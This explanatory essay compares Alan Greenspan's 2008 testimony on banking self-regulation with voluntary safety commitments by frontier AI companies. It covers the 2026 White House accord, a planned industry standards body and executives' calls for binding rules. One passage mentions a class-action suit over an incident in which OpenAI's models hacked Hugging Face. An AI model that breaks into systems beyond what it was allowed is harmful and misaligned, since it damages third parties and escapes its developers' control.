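# Greenspan's 2008 "flaw" testimony as an argument against AI industry self-regulation

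## What Greenspan told Congress in October 2008

Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for eighteen and a half years, until 2006. On 23 October 2008, during a banking crisis, he told a committee of the House of Representatives that he had made a mistake in presuming that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. He added that he had found a "flaw" in his model of how the world works. Writers on artificial intelligence now use the admission, or the crisis behind it, as an argument against self-regulation by AI companies. Self-regulation here means that an industry or firm sets and polices its own rules and no outside body can compel it.

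The argument, made by analogy, is that banks had every reason to stay solvent and some of the largest still failed to, so it would be unwise to rely on the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general models. A voluntary commitment here is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The strength of the analogy depends partly on what Greenspan conceded that morning, and the transcript shows that he hedged much more than his most famous phrase suggests.

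### The crisis behind the hearing

The trouble began with subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Through securitisation, lenders could bundle these loans and sell investors claims on the repayments, so the original lender no longer bore all the risk. Greenspan's figures showed subprime loans growing from about 7 percent of new American mortgages to 20 percent by 2005 (*The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2010, the official record of the hearing from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform). Credit rating agencies, the firms that grade debt for investors, gave top grades to securities built from risky mortgages. House prices peaked in early 2006 and then fell, borrowers defaulted, and investors around the world took heavy losses.

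Credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, spread the damage. Before 2008 their sellers faced little regulation. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, put the face value of the swaps outstanding at $58 trillion. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the insurer AIG, which had speculated in the swaps, needed an $85 billion government rescue. Congress then approved $700 billion to support the banks.

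### Greenspan's case for private regulation

Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, opened the questioning by reading four of Greenspan's earlier statements. In 1994 Greenspan had told Congress that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to market regulation. In 1997 he saw no need for the government to regulate "off-exchange" derivatives, which are contracts made privately between two parties, with a value that depends on the price of something else, such as a currency. In 2002, when senators proposed new rules after the collapse of the energy trader Enron, he wrote to them that there was no public policy case for intervening. Early in 2008 he wrote that bank loan officers knew far more than bank regulators about the firms they dealt with.

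The 1997 quotation left out that Greenspan's sentence, from *Government regulation and derivative contracts* (1997), covers only deals between institutions. He allowed in the same speech that some regulation might suit deals with retail customers. The speech also sets out the theory that failed in 2008. Greenspan argued that no market is ever truly unregulated, because the participants' self-interest generates private regulation. A dealer needs a sound credit rating and a good reputation to win business, and its counterparties check its finances, limit their exposure and ask for collateral. He argued that government rules can weaken these habits, since people who think the state is protecting them take less care, which is a form of moral hazard. But he said government regulation might help where incentives for private regulation are weak or participants lack the ability to look after their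 own interests, conditions that in hindsight describe the subprime market fairly well.

Much of the October testimony had already appeared in the *Financial Times* that spring. In March, Greenspan (2008), in *We will never have a perfect model of risk*, expressed "shocked disbelief" at the lenders' failure, and in the next sentence hoped that "financial self-regulation" would not be among the casualties. He also wrote, but did not repeat to the committee, that firms often behave badly in a boom because they fear permanently losing market share if they stay out, not because they fail to see that risks are underpriced. In April, replying to economists who had attacked the article, Greenspan (2008), in *A response to my critics*, called himself "surprised and appalled" by the collapse in banks' lending standards. He concluded that the checks firms make on one another needed repair, and that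 abandoning them would leave regulation to people who knew less.

### The exchange with Waxman

Asked whether he had been wrong, Greenspan said "Partially" and asked to take the problem in parts. He said derivatives moved risk from people who could hardly absorb it to people with the capital to do so, and were "working well". Waxman asked whether he still thought he had been right to oppose regulating them. Greenspan replied that it depended on the kind. He said that credit default swaps had "serious problems", but that most derivatives dealt with interest rates and foreign exchange, and that those were the only kinds that existed when the main debate began in 1999.

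Waxman turned to Greenspan's prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), in which Greenspan had written that those who looked to lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders' equity, "myself especially", were in a state of shocked disbelief. (Shareholders' equity is what a firm's owners would have left after it paid its debts, so it is the first thing they lose when the firm fails.) Waxman said this sounded like an admission that trusting the market to regulate itself had been a serious mistake. Greenspan agreed for some products but not for others. Asked where he had gone wrong, he said he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", especially banks, made them "best capable of protecting their own shareholders and their equity in the firms."

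That sentence covers a firm's care for its own owners but not the harm its decisions do to other people, which economists call an externality. John Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, raised this omission later in the session. He said that the market may punish a reckless driver with a crash, but that in the meantime the driver can run over a lot of innocent bystanders, and that Greenspan had not conceded that flaw. Greenspan did not reply.

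Greenspan qualified the admission immediately. He said he had learned, from eighteen years as a regulator and about as long in the private sector, that loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than "even our best regulators at the Fed". He therefore did not think the failure of private supervision proved that public supervisors would have done better. He said that a "critical pillar" of free markets had broken down, that he still did not fully understand why, and that he would change his views if the facts changed.

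Greenspan used the word "flaw" a few minutes later, when Waxman raised ideology. Waxman quoted him as having written in his April article that "we have tried regulation" and that none of it had meaningfully worked. The original reads "regulation ranging from heavy to central planning", so Waxman had turned a remark about heavy regulation into one about all regulation. He asked whether Greenspan's ideology had pushed him into decisions he now regretted. Greenspan replied that everyone needs an ideology, meaning a conceptual framework for dealing with reality, and that the question is whether it is accurate. "I found a flaw," he said, adding that he did not know "how significant or permanent it is". When Waxman repeated the phrase, Greenspan said the flaw was in his model of "the critical functioning structure that defines how the world works". Waxman took this to mean that Greenspan's view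 of the world, his ideology, was not right and was not working. "Precisely," said Greenspan, explaining that he was shocked because he had seen it work exceptionally well for forty years or more.

Greenspan's "precisely" is the strongest evidence in the record for reading his testimony as a general recantation, and it is fair to quote it. But he was agreeing with Waxman's paraphrase, seconds after saying he did not know how much the flaw mattered, and little else in the session of nearly four hours supports that reading.

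Press versions differ in places from the official text. *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008), the *New York Times* report, quotes Greenspan as saying "myself included" instead of "myself especially", which makes the admission slightly less personal. The transcript printed by The Washington Times (2008) includes the words "in the reality" in Waxman's question about the flaw, which is only "You found a flaw?" in the official text.

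### Gramlich's warning and the Fed's unused power

Waxman also charged that the Fed had the authority to curb reckless mortgage lending but did not use it. Around 2000, Fed governor Edward Gramlich came to Greenspan's office with worries about predatory lending. According to Waxman, Gramlich, the Treasury and the federal housing department all urged Greenspan to regulate, and he did not listen. Greenspan questioned that account. He remembered telling Gramlich that he doubted the effort would succeed. He then expected the subcommittee in charge of consumer affairs to bring proposals to the full board, and when none came, he presumed that its members did not think the matter serious enough. Gramlich had died before the hearing.

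Greenspan also cited his oath of office in his defense. He said he had carried out the will of Congress rather than his "own predilections", and had always voted with the board's majority. Waxman observed that Greenspan could not have voted on rules that never came before the board.

John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, read from the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, which said the board "shall" prohibit mortgage refinancing practices that it finds to be abusive. The board's 2001 rules covered only high-cost mortgages and, by Tierney's count, left out about 99 percent of subprime loans. Greenspan answered that the Fed's staff thought perhaps 10 percent of the practices were self-evidently unfair and deceptive, but that the great majority would need a jury trial or a similar process to settle. He told Sarbanes that until late 2005 the Fed had no idea how large the subprime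 market had grown.

The appeal to the will of Congress looks weak because the statute used the word "shall". The duty applied only once the board had found a practice abusive, which left it some discretion. Still, by Greenspan's own account, the Fed had a legal power that its chairman doubted was of much use, so the episode is as much about a reluctant regulator as about unsupervised lenders. He had gone a little further in his April article than in his testimony, writing that tighter rules would "probably" have contained some of the lenders' worst conduct, though the broader crisis would likely have come anyway.

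### The remedies he proposed

Greenspan asked for new rules in his prepared statement. He traced the collapse to securitisation. Investor demand for subprime securities was so strong, he argued, that the firms issuing them believed they could sell them before putting their own shareholders' capital at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of the loans. He reluctantly saw no choice but to require all securitisers to keep "a meaningful part" of what they issued, though he gave no percentage. The rule would be compulsory, but it was meant to work through self-interest, by giving firms a reason to care whether borrowers could repay.

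His second proposal, a legally defined process for settling credit default swaps, bears more directly on voluntary arrangements. When a borrower defaults, the seller of a swap pays out and has a legal right to the defaulted debt in exchange. By 2008 the swaps totaled ten times the debt they insured, so there was far too little debt to hand over, and traders agreed among themselves to settle in cash, though no law required it. Greenspan wanted the process defined in law because "at some point, the voluntary agreement process is going to break down".

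He also suggested higher capital charges or fees for firms that had become too big to fail, because investors assumed the government stood behind these firms and so lent to them at low rates. He did not object to regulating the most complex instruments, but he resisted going further. He argued that regulation depends on forecasts, and that a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time is doing exceptionally well. He said rules strict enough to prevent a once-in-a-century crisis would be "so onerous" that they would hold down growth and living standards. He also expected chastened investors to restrain the markets more than any planned reform would.

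Cox gave the bluntest verdict on voluntary schemes that day. Since 2004 the SEC had supervised the parent companies of the big investment banks only with their consent, because it had no statutory power to compel them. "Voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates does not work," Cox told the committee; he had already ended the programme. Bear Stearns, one of the banks in it, had met every capital and liquidity requirement, but in March 2008 its available funds dropped from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days. Cox blamed the capital and liquidity measures as well as the lack of legal power, and the same measures had failed at commercial banks, where supervision was compulsory. Even so, his testimony supports the case against voluntary commitments better than Greenspan's does.

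### Later explanations

Greenspan kept working on the question he had left open. In a 2010 paper, *The Crisis*, he put much of the blame on banks that held too little capital and called for higher requirements. That same year, he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been right about 70 percent of the time and wrong 30 percent. In his 2013 book, *The Map and the Territory*, he returned to the swings of euphoria and fear he had described in March 2008.

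In a March 2011 article, he attacked the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the crisis, and warned that it would have unforeseen harmful effects. Credit Writedowns' *Greenspan was right after all* (2011), a hostile commentary, treats the article as an apology to fellow believers for his 2008 apology. The article seems more consistent with his testimony than that, since he had told the committee at length how little regulators can foresee. Greenspan died on 22 June 2026. The Associated Press obituary, Wiseman and Rugaber's *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan dies at 100* (2026), quotes him as saying "I made a mistake".

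What Greenspan conceded:

- He was wrong to presume that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders.
- His model of how markets work had a flaw, of a size and permanence he could not judge.
- Credit default swaps needed a settlement process fixed in law.
- Firms that securitise loans should have to keep part of what they issue.

What he did not concede:

- That regulators would have judged the loans better than loan officers, or seen the crisis coming.
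- That he had been wrong about derivatives other than credit default swaps.
- That he had brushed aside Gramlich's warning or neglected a legal duty.
- That markets fail to protect people outside the firm.

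## The case against trusting AI companies' voluntary commitments

The case against relying on AI companies' promises starts from Greenspan's narrow concession about shareholders, because care for its own owners is about the least one can expect of a firm. If banks could not manage that, it seems risky to rest other people's safety on a company's sense of its own interest. The argument runs as follows:

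1. Before 2008, lenders had strong reasons not to ruin their owners, and they knew more about their loans than regulators did.
2. Some of the largest ruined their owners anyway.
3. So self-interest and superior knowledge do not together guarantee that a firm will avoid disaster.
4. AI companies' safety promises also rest on self-interest and superior knowledge, since no outside body can compel the companies to keep them.
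5. So those promises are not enough on their own.

The lesson drawn from the banks, that self-interest is not enough to ensure prudence, is hard to dispute because one clear failure refutes a guarantee. But the lesson does not show how often self-interest fails, and it does not rule out that voluntary commitments do some good. The argument depends mostly on the comparison between lenders and AI companies.

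The comparison gets some support from remarks made at the White House on 29 September 2026, when AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." Huang's claim about self-interest closely resembles what Greenspan had presumed about banks. Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Greenspan had made much the same argument about knowledge when he defended loan officers against bank regulators.

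One can accept that AI companies know more than regulators and still not trust the companies to regulate themselves. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) wrote that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, but they also warned that relying too much on industry self-regulation fails to hold AI producers "accountable to democratic demands". Both had industry ties, Gillian Hadfield to OpenAI and Jack Clark to Anthropic.

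The companies may also know less about their models than the lenders knew about their loans. A loan officer could at least check a borrower's income, but Aguilera points out in *The Perils of Self-Regulation*, in the Cornell Policy Review, that many AI models are "black boxes" even to their developers. A company can know far more about its model than any regulator does and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

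### Who bears the loss

People who distrust the companies' promises tend to think the case against self-regulation is stronger for AI than for banking, mainly because so much of the harm would fall on outsiders. After the September accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said competition was driving AI developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He called for legal liability and regulation instead of self-policing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

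A company's interest can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose that launching a model will earn a company $10 million but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $5 billion. The company can lose at most $500 million, which is all it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 million. That is less than it will earn, so it launches. Society's expected loss is $50 million. Unless customers and other people gain at least another $40 million from the model, society would be better off without the launch.

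The result depends on the chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Is the gain of 10 worth it for the company? | Is it worth it for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 3% | 15 | 150 | No | No |

The company breaks even at a 2 percent chance of disaster, where its expected loss reaches 10. Society breaks even at 0.2 percent. Between those figures, a company that calculates correctly and serves its shareholders faithfully will launch a model that society should refuse. The same gap leads the company to spend too little on safety. A test that cuts the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the expected loss by 25 for society but only 2.5 for the company, so a company guided by its own interest will pay no more than 2.5 for it.

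At a 1 percent risk, the company still protects its shareholders, which is consistent with Greenspan's old theory. His admission is about something closer to the 3 percent case, where the launch is a bad bet for the shareholders themselves. The theory predicted that a firm would turn down such a bet, but the lenders in effect took it, failing to protect themselves even against their own share of the loss.

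A firm might do that because it thinks the chance is 1 percent when it is 3 percent, or because the people making the decision collect their bonuses whatever happens to the owners. Either way, the harm to outsiders adds to the owners' losses. In the example, a company that mistakes a 3 percent chance for 1 percent goes ahead, at an expected cost to society of 150.

The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. If the problem is that outsiders bear the loss, making companies pay for the harm they cause should help, and the courts may already do some of this. Duball notes that Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. OpenAI faces a class-action suit over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But liability stops working once a company has nothing left to pay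 with, which in the example happens at 500. And if a company misjudges the risk to itself, liability will not correct the mistake, because the company does not expect to have to pay. Someone else would have to check its judgement before the launch.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House, including on security testing and transparency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, praised the commitments at a hearing the following week but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He said that several amounted to a promise to give the problem attention on the most serious issues. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that he credited this criticism to the testimony of the witnesses, who included Dario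 Amodei of Anthropic.

Amodei told the senators that he hoped for "a race to the top on safety", in which one company's good practice inspires others to do better. This attractive idea relies on competition where Greenspan had relied on counterparties and credit ratings. Blumenthal wanted enforceable laws. He cited social media, not the banks, as the warning from history, because he thought Congress had delayed and disregarded the dangers.

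Trump signed the September 2026 accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, in the Free Press Journal, lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Under the controls, companies are to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" (alignment is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend). An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's own board reads the auditors' reports.

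Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers. As Duball observes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public and so might have been able to act against a company that broke its promise. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

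The signers did not present the accord as a complete answer. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable. He saw the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though it left questions unanswered.

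The accord is therefore plainly a voluntary commitment, but the September plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI is harder to classify. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body whose rules bind its members.

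The planned authority would have no such supervisor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies were pressing ahead "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had announced no decision on its enforcement powers. If it has none, it will be closer to a shared set of promises than to FINRA.

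The companies would have preferred federal oversight to this, Stan writes, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The heads of all three had asked in July for something stronger than promises, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so apparently they did not think promises were enough either. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a federally overseen industry body whose reviews would start out voluntary and could become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that could use access to models and markets as leverage.

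The plan also lacks the support of the whole industry. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stays out, it could launch the kind of model that the members have agreed to hold back, and the members would feel the same fear of losing market share that Greenspan had seen among firms in a boom.

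### Who makes the argument, and who cites Greenspan

Aguilera, an attorney who advises Democrats in the Tennessee Senate, compares AI companies to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. He writes that banks assured regulators that products such as credit default swaps were "well-managed and internally regulated", and that regulators, swayed by talk of innovation, were slow to step in. He thinks AI companies face similar pressures, and that their voluntary ethics initiatives work "more as reputational insurance than genuine safeguards". He wants an independent agency with the power to make and enforce rules.

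Aguilera also writes that the SEC later acknowledged that the self-regulation of investment banks had contributed to the crisis. He cites no source, but Cox told Waxman's committee something similar. However, the SEC's consent-based programme involved more outside scrutiny than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Aguilera never mentions Greenspan.

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary for financial institutions at the US Treasury, draws on finance more widely. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, published on 23 September 2026, he allows that self-regulatory organizations could be a piece of the puzzle, "but never the entire thing". The White House accord was still six days away, and the proposal under discussion was an industry standards body. Steele also worries that new rules could entrench the leading companies, enriching them and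 their backers while the public pays. That danger would remain even if every company kept its word, since the incumbents would be following rules that suited them.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote about the subject twice that autumn for the Brookings Institution. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is about getting AI labs to make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), published after the accord, he objects that the companies remain free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight". This differs from the complaint about the banks, which failed at something everyone agreed they should do, because a company that writes its own obligations can meet all of them and still have promised very little.

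Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the board after he returned. OpenAI's structure was supposed to make self-governance work, because a nonprofit board with a duty to the public mission controlled the business. Their account, published in *The Economist* in May 2024, is evidence from inside an AI company and doesn't depend on an analogy with banks, but they were on the losing side of the dispute they describe.

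Other writers use financial history to make different points. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), an OECD working-paper author compares governments facing Big Tech with the financial regulators who struggled before 2008, which puts the weakness in the state rather than in the firms. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, likens AI to the finance industry of the 1930s. Common Dreams' *The Price of Deregulation* (2026) cites 2008 against asking AI companies "to police themselves", but its main concern is a crash in AI investment that would hurt ordinary workers, not a dangerous model.

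*When the invisible hand isn't a firm hand*, a work on market discipline that is not about AI, quotes Greenspan's sentence about shareholders as "perhaps the most compelling confession" that markets do not sufficiently guard against bad behaviour. Because the sentence concerns only shareholders, it does not support so broad a claim, and an argument about AI could easily overstate it in the same way. Sarbanes's remark about a reckless driver, from the same hearing, better supports an argument about harm to outsiders.

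## The case that the testimony does not rule out self-regulation

The argument from 2008 depends on the crisis having been a test of industry self-regulation. Defenders of self-regulation can answer that it was a test of something else, or that the result is little evidence about government regulators or AI companies. These objections limit what Greenspan's testimony can prove, although some also count against voluntary commitments.

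### Banks already had regulators

American banks answered to several federal agencies in 2008, which makes them an odd example of self-regulation. At the hearing, Tom Davis of Virginia, the senior Republican on Waxman's committee, denied that deregulation had allowed the crisis. He blamed a "mish-mash of regulations and regulators", each with too narrow a view of the market (Davis, 2008, *Statement of Rep. Tom Davis*). In 2005 John Snow, Treasury secretary from 2003 to 2006, had called in the agencies that oversaw mortgages to ask whether lenders were creating undue risk, and found that each had only a partial view.

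Davis put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at the core of the crisis. Congress had set up these two shareholder-owned companies to support the mortgage market by buying loans from lenders. Investors assumed that the government backed the companies' debt, so the companies could borrow almost as cheaply as the Treasury. Snow told the committee that anyone who can borrow at government rates can make money on any other financial instrument, so the two companies had a reason to borrow enormous sums and buy whatever they could.

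One can extend the argument to ordinary banks, though Davis did not. Insured depositors have little reason to ask how their bank lends, and creditors who expect a rescue may not charge a reckless bank more. The bank's owners then keep the profits from risky bets without paying fully for the risk. On this view, the government had weakened the checks Greenspan was counting on, and lenders might have taken more care without its help.

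But much of the damage came from places where supervision was thin. According to figures Waxman read into the record of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together bought only 2.9 percent of subprime loans in 2006, at the height of the boom, and 13.7 percent in 2007. Greenspan and Cox called the two companies a significant factor but not the primary cause. Waxman said that unregulated mortgage brokers had made most of the subprime loans. Davis replied, fairly, that the states regulated the brokers. Nobody regulated credit default swaps, however. Lehman and Bear Stearns did not fund themselves with insured deposits, and Cox said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the investment banks' freedom to withdraw from SEC supervision had weakened that supervision. The Fed had made little use of its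 power over abusive mortgages.

Expected rescues are harder to dismiss, because a firm can benefit from them without taking deposits. But AI companies have a similar advantage, since they would not have to pay for all the damage a catastrophe caused. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, argues that AI companies will discount the risk of ruinous lawsuits because they know they could not pay the damages (Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). If moral hazard explains the banks' behavior, it is also a reason to worry about AI companies.

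### Whether Greenspan confessed to the right mistake

Two days after Greenspan's death in June 2026, Chris Hughes attacked the obituaries in *Greenspan Was the Creator of His Own Disaster* for crediting Greenspan with "a single, flattering flaw", that he had trusted markets too much. Hughes (2026) considers this charge too generous because Greenspan "never left markets to run themselves". He argues that Greenspan used the Fed's power to encourage financial innovation and stood ready to support markets when they fell.

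The main example is derivatives, a market that grew from about $4.5 trillion to $28 trillion in the four years to 1998. Brooksley Born, who ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wanted basic rules for it. Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, his deputy Larry Summers and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, met her at the Treasury that spring and rejected the idea. By Born's account, Summers later phoned to say he had 13 bankers in his office who predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. Five months after the Treasury meeting, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed and the Fed arranged its rescue. Born resigned the next year, and Congress then took away her agency's authority over these contracts.

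If Hughes is right, Greenspan explained his own failure poorly. He told Congress that he had relied on self-interest, but he had also spent years shaping the conditions in which it operated. The crisis would then be better evidence of what happens when a government takes an industry's side than of what happens when it leaves the industry alone.

That would not help the defenders of self-regulation much. In Hughes's account, bankers lobbied against outside rules and senior officials agreed, which left the industry to police itself with the state's approval. Some of his evidence also supports the charge he calls too generous, that Greenspan trusted markets too much. Greenspan once told Born over lunch that he saw no need for laws against fraud, because a crook would soon lose his customers.

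Hughes does weaken one argument from the testimony, that something must be true because even Greenspan admitted it. His admission carries less weight if he misunderstood what he had done. But the lenders' losses do not depend on his explanation of them, so someone can argue from the crisis itself without citing him.

### Regulators may do no better

Even if self-interest failed, it does not follow that regulators would have succeeded. Greenspan thought they would not have, because loan officers knew more than regulators did. Bill Sali, an Idaho Republican, thought the witnesses' agencies had probably had enough authority to avoid most of the trouble, and asked them how giving "more regulators more power" would change anything. The Fed alone had a research staff of 450, about half of them economists with doctorates, and it did not foresee the crisis.

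This objection is correct but limited. The banks' failure is evidence that AI companies' promises are not enough on their own. The argument for government regulation also needs the premise that some outside body would do some part of the job better than the companies, by enough to justify the cost.

Supporters of regulation usually supply that premise without claiming that regulators know more than companies do. A regulator earns nothing from launching a model, so it can refuse permission to a company that fails to make its case, even if the company understands the model better. A rule that binds every company also removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. Thomas relies heavily on this point, because a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next one. Even a fairly crude rule could help, as long as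 no company can avoid it.

Outsiders may also see things that insiders miss. A loan officer knows the borrower but not how many other lenders are making similar loans. Greenspan partly conceded this when he told Sali that the Fed had "a much better record forecasting than the private sector", though it was still often wrong. Lenders did know more about individual loans, but the disaster came from thousands of similar loans failing together.

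Cox rejected Sali's premise altogether because the agencies' legal powers had gaps. He also thought the crisis had shown that the SEC's compulsory regulation of brokerage firms works, though as the SEC's chairman he had an obvious reason to say so. Commercial banks also failed under compulsory supervision, so the record of 2008 leaves the extra premise plausible but far from proved.

The premise also depends on who the regulator is. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Fed answers to the White House (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Any official in charge of AI would work for a president who had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That official might be unable to stop a launch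 even without having a stake in it.

### AI companies are asking for limits

The mortgage industry did not ask Congress to restrain it. When Snow called for a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, he met what he called "ferocious opposition". John Mica, a Florida Republican, said the two companies had spent $178 million on lobbying over ten years. Leading AI companies have behaved differently. On 30 November 2026, leaders of three of them called for limits within hours of one another.

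Anthropic's chief executive asked for the most detailed rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases and training runs. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The last two principles would slow development, one by preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement and the other by moderating the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one defecting company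 is enough to put the public at risk.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Hassabis did less, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

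These appeals do weaken the comparison with the banks. Lenders who thought house prices would keep rising had no reason to hold back, but executives who expect a disaster at least know what to guard against. Anthropic has also acted on its worries. It put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model in research on future ones.

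But critics doubt the companies' motives. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that an earlier set of Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the November essay met a "chilly reception" outside the company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies end up controlling the rules. He argued that big companies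 can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

Thomas has a partial answer to Sacks. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep out a serious competitor, and a law could exempt developers below a certain level of computing power or revenue. This addresses the cost of the rules, but incumbents could still shape the rules' content in their own favor.

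The appeals are a weak defense of voluntary commitments. If the executives are sincere, people who know the technology well are warning that promises will not be enough, and if they are seeking an advantage, that is hardly a reason to rely on their promises. VandeHei and Allen report, for example, that Amodei wants a legal pause of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

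### The case for trusting the companies

Some executives defend self-regulation more directly. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, two months before he called for limits, Altman said that "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing". He promised that companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of capabilities. Zuckerberg then wrote that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind, and that liability for harm gave labs "a strong incentive" to prevent it (Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*).

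Zuckerberg's defense is almost exactly the theory that Greenspan gave up, but Altman appealed to conscience. Greenspan never said that bankers' consciences would protect anybody, so his testimony cannot refute the claim that Altman's conscience will. However, outsiders have no way to check that claim beforehand.

Zuckerberg's reliance on liability has another weakness. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp observes that if enforcement after the fact were effective, it would be hard to see why so many organizations set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products (Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*).

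Amodei's "race to the top" also relies on incentives, and he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei offers this as his own experience, without figures. Easy, visible practices could plausibly spread this way, but a practice that delays a company's work by months seems less likely to.

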